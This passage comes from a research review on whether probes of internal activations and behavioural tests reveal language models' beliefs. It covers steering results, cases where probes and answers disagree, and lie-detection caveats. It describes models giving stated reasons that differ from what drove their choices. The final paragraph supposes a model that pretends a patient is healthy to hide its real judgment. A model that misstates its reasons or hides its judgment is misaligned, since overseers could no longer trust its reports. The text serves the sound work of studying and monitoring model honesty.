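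To separate general directions from specific ones, they trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave several directions that each worked across subjects. They removed those directions, then the ones shared by only some subjects, and trained probes on single subjects. The resulting directions still worked well on their own subject but were close to chance on the rest.

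They then tested use by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering along the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer was four times as likely as the wrong one, these changes would make it about 4.2 and 3.7 times as likely, respectively. The effects were larger (about +0.10 and −0.11) where the model was already confident of the correct answer, and minimal where it initially favored the wrong one.

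On Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, this counts against calling the general direction belief. The direction meets their uniformity criterion, but the model does not seem to use it as it should use a belief about facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe can build a general direction by combining specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring the model, even though the model does not use it.

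This evidence does not settle the matter. The effects are small, and the steering was done at one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The questions were all factual, but the general direction also had to fit the sycophancy data. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference even more, so the general direction may have done badly because of what the two share. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that steering along a truth direction favored correct answers, though they used other directions and models. A fairer test of a general direction would use several kinds of task, including ones that require the model to act on a fact instead of recalling it.

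The specific directions have the opposite problem: they meet the use criterion but not the uniformity criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein allow a more complicated decoding method, as long as it works across subjects. If researchers could predict which direction a model uses for each subject, the whole collection could count as one representation of belief. Without such a rule, they would have to find a new direction for every subject and could not read beliefs on subjects for which they lack labels.

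### When the probe and the answer disagree

An early attempt to explain why probes and answers disagree came from Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They compared linear probes with the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that were already old, and distinguished three cases:

- Confabulation: the model is confidently wrong, and the probe is uncertain.
- Deception: the model is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right.
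- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

Their "deception" requires only a confident disagreement, not an intention to mislead. It was rare on two of the three datasets. The third, a set of true and false factual claims, had a significant number of cases, but the probe also made many errors on it. The table gives the accuracy on GPT-J.

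| Method | General yes-or-no questions | Science exam questions | Factual claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

On science questions, the weighted average was nearly two points better than the probe, so the model's answers must have contained information the probe missed. The probe was also better calibrated, meaning its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. But the probe had learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of question, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on the factual claims, though the probe was 1.7 points ahead on the general ones. Some of the supposed hidden knowledge was therefore the benefit of training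 on the task.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a much larger disagreement. They asked the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right 50% of the time. A linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

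This could be concealed knowledge, where the model has computed which conclusions are valid but something keeps the result out of its answer. Or it could be unused information, where the activations for valid and invalid conclusions differ in a way a probe can learn to detect, but the model never uses that difference to judge validity.

Villuri and colleagues looked at the model's scores for the words "YES" and "NO" just before it chose one. They called the "YES" score minus the "NO" score the margin. The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above 0. Suppose the margins are 3.6 and 3.2 for two valid conclusions and 2.7 and 2.1 for two invalid ones. The model answers "YES" to all four, even though the valid ones have larger margins. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.9 would make all four answers right.

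In the experiment, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information the probe could read had reached the output. Villuri and colleagues then chose a new cut-off and tested it only on logical structures they had not used to choose it.

| Size of model (parameters) | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy with a new cut-off | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
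| 4 billion | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one partly because 113 of its answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO". For the smallest model, putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the cut-off. The examples centered the margins near 0, largely preserved their order, and raised accuracy to about 81%.

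Neither reading fits this result well. The information affected the probabilities of the two words, so it was not hidden from the output. The model was simply biased towards "YES". A lie detector that flagged the model's wrong answers because the probe disagreed would misclassify a badly placed cut-off as dishonesty.

Villuri and colleagues reserve the term "concealment" for cases where a probe does well but the margin is no better than chance, so moving the cut-off wouldn't help. If both do badly, the model may have no verdict to find. When they asked the smallest model where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, the probe's AUROC was only 0.581 and the margin's was 0.538. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587, which makes it more plausible that the model has information its answer doesn't reflect.

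Even on the logic task, the probe had a small advantage that the margin can't explain. The probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model answered wrongly. The information behind this advantage could be concealed or unused. Villuri and colleagues did not steer the models, so their results don't show which.

Logical validity also did not account for all of the probe's signal. Without the premises, a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions sounded less plausible. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. For those sentences, the model must have combined the premises with the conclusion in some way.

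When a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, researchers should therefore first compare the probe with the model's output probabilities. If the probe is still more accurate, steering can show whether the extra information affects the model's behavior. Researchers can also give the model a different task that depends on the verdict, such as choosing which of two proofs to build on. If the model chooses the valid proof but still calls both valid, it is using the verdict without reporting it. If it chooses at random, that suggests it doesn't use the verdict, provided it understands the task.

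### Testing for belief through behavior

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that interpreting a model's internals depends on behavioral evidence. One can also test for belief through behavior alone, by checking whether a single belief would explain many different responses.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) did this in three settings. Models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each setting had 500 cases, and each model got 16 separate questions about every case, including requests for a probability, decisions such as whether to test the patient, and bets.

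They assumed that a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. For each yes-or-no decision,

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

α and β are the same for every case, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. With β = 4 and α = 2.77, the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when z is 1/3. The probability of "yes" is 94% at z = 0.5 and only 6% at z = 0.2. These restrictions matter because a sufficiently flexible formula could reproduce almost any behavior from a single number.

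Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the method still worked on question types and subjects outside the data used to fit it.

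They also checked how much they could learn by just asking the model for a probability. Suppose predictions based on all the other responses rank 90% of pairs correctly, and predictions based only on the stated probability rank 87% correctly. Guessing would get 50%, so the stated probability recovers 37 of the 40 percentage points of improvement over guessing, or about 93%. For the best models, the actual share recovered was over 90%. This suggests that a capable model's stated probability is a good measure of the belief behind its decisions, at least when the model has no incentive to hide that belief.

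Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. Acting once the probability reaches one third, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and accepting a bet that wins $2 or loses $1 all imply the same threshold. Yet models often required a higher probability before accepting the bet, though the strongest models showed little of this effect. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model's responses may still reflect the same belief, which the model doesn't convert consistently into numbers.

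A model's belief can also change while it reasons. Researchers had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. A probe reading taken before the model starts to reason might therefore differ from the belief that guides its decision, without either being wrong.

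In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. From these choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute.

Suppose the weights for drugs are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.3 for adherence. Drug A is one level better than Drug B on efficacy and durability, one level worse on safety, and equal on adherence. The total is 1.5 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 1.1 in favor of A, and efficacy contributes most. If the model chooses A and gives durability as its main reason, the stated reason doesn't match the inferred one.

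The estimated weights correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the model's stated reason matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. In some mismatches, two attributes were nearly tied. To check the rest, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the prompt in 314 mismatches. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated reason, so the inferred reasons were a better guide to what influenced the choice.

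They call these patterns "superficial belief", in line with the dispositional account. But a tendency to weigh efficacy above safety is closer to a preference than to a belief about the facts. Their results are still a reason not to validate a probe with a model's explanations alone, since a model's stated probability may fit its decisions even when its explanation of those decisions is wrong.

Behavior could be a better check on whether a probe reads credences. A researcher could infer z for a set of cases from a model's decisions, then test whether the probe's scores match z and whether steering along the probe's direction shifts all the decisions together. This would work only where the model has no motive to mislead. If a model consistently acted as though a patient were healthy in order to hide its real judgment, the inferred z would describe the pretense. To find that judgment, the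 researcher would need a decision that the model did not recognize as relevant, such as the gendered French translation.
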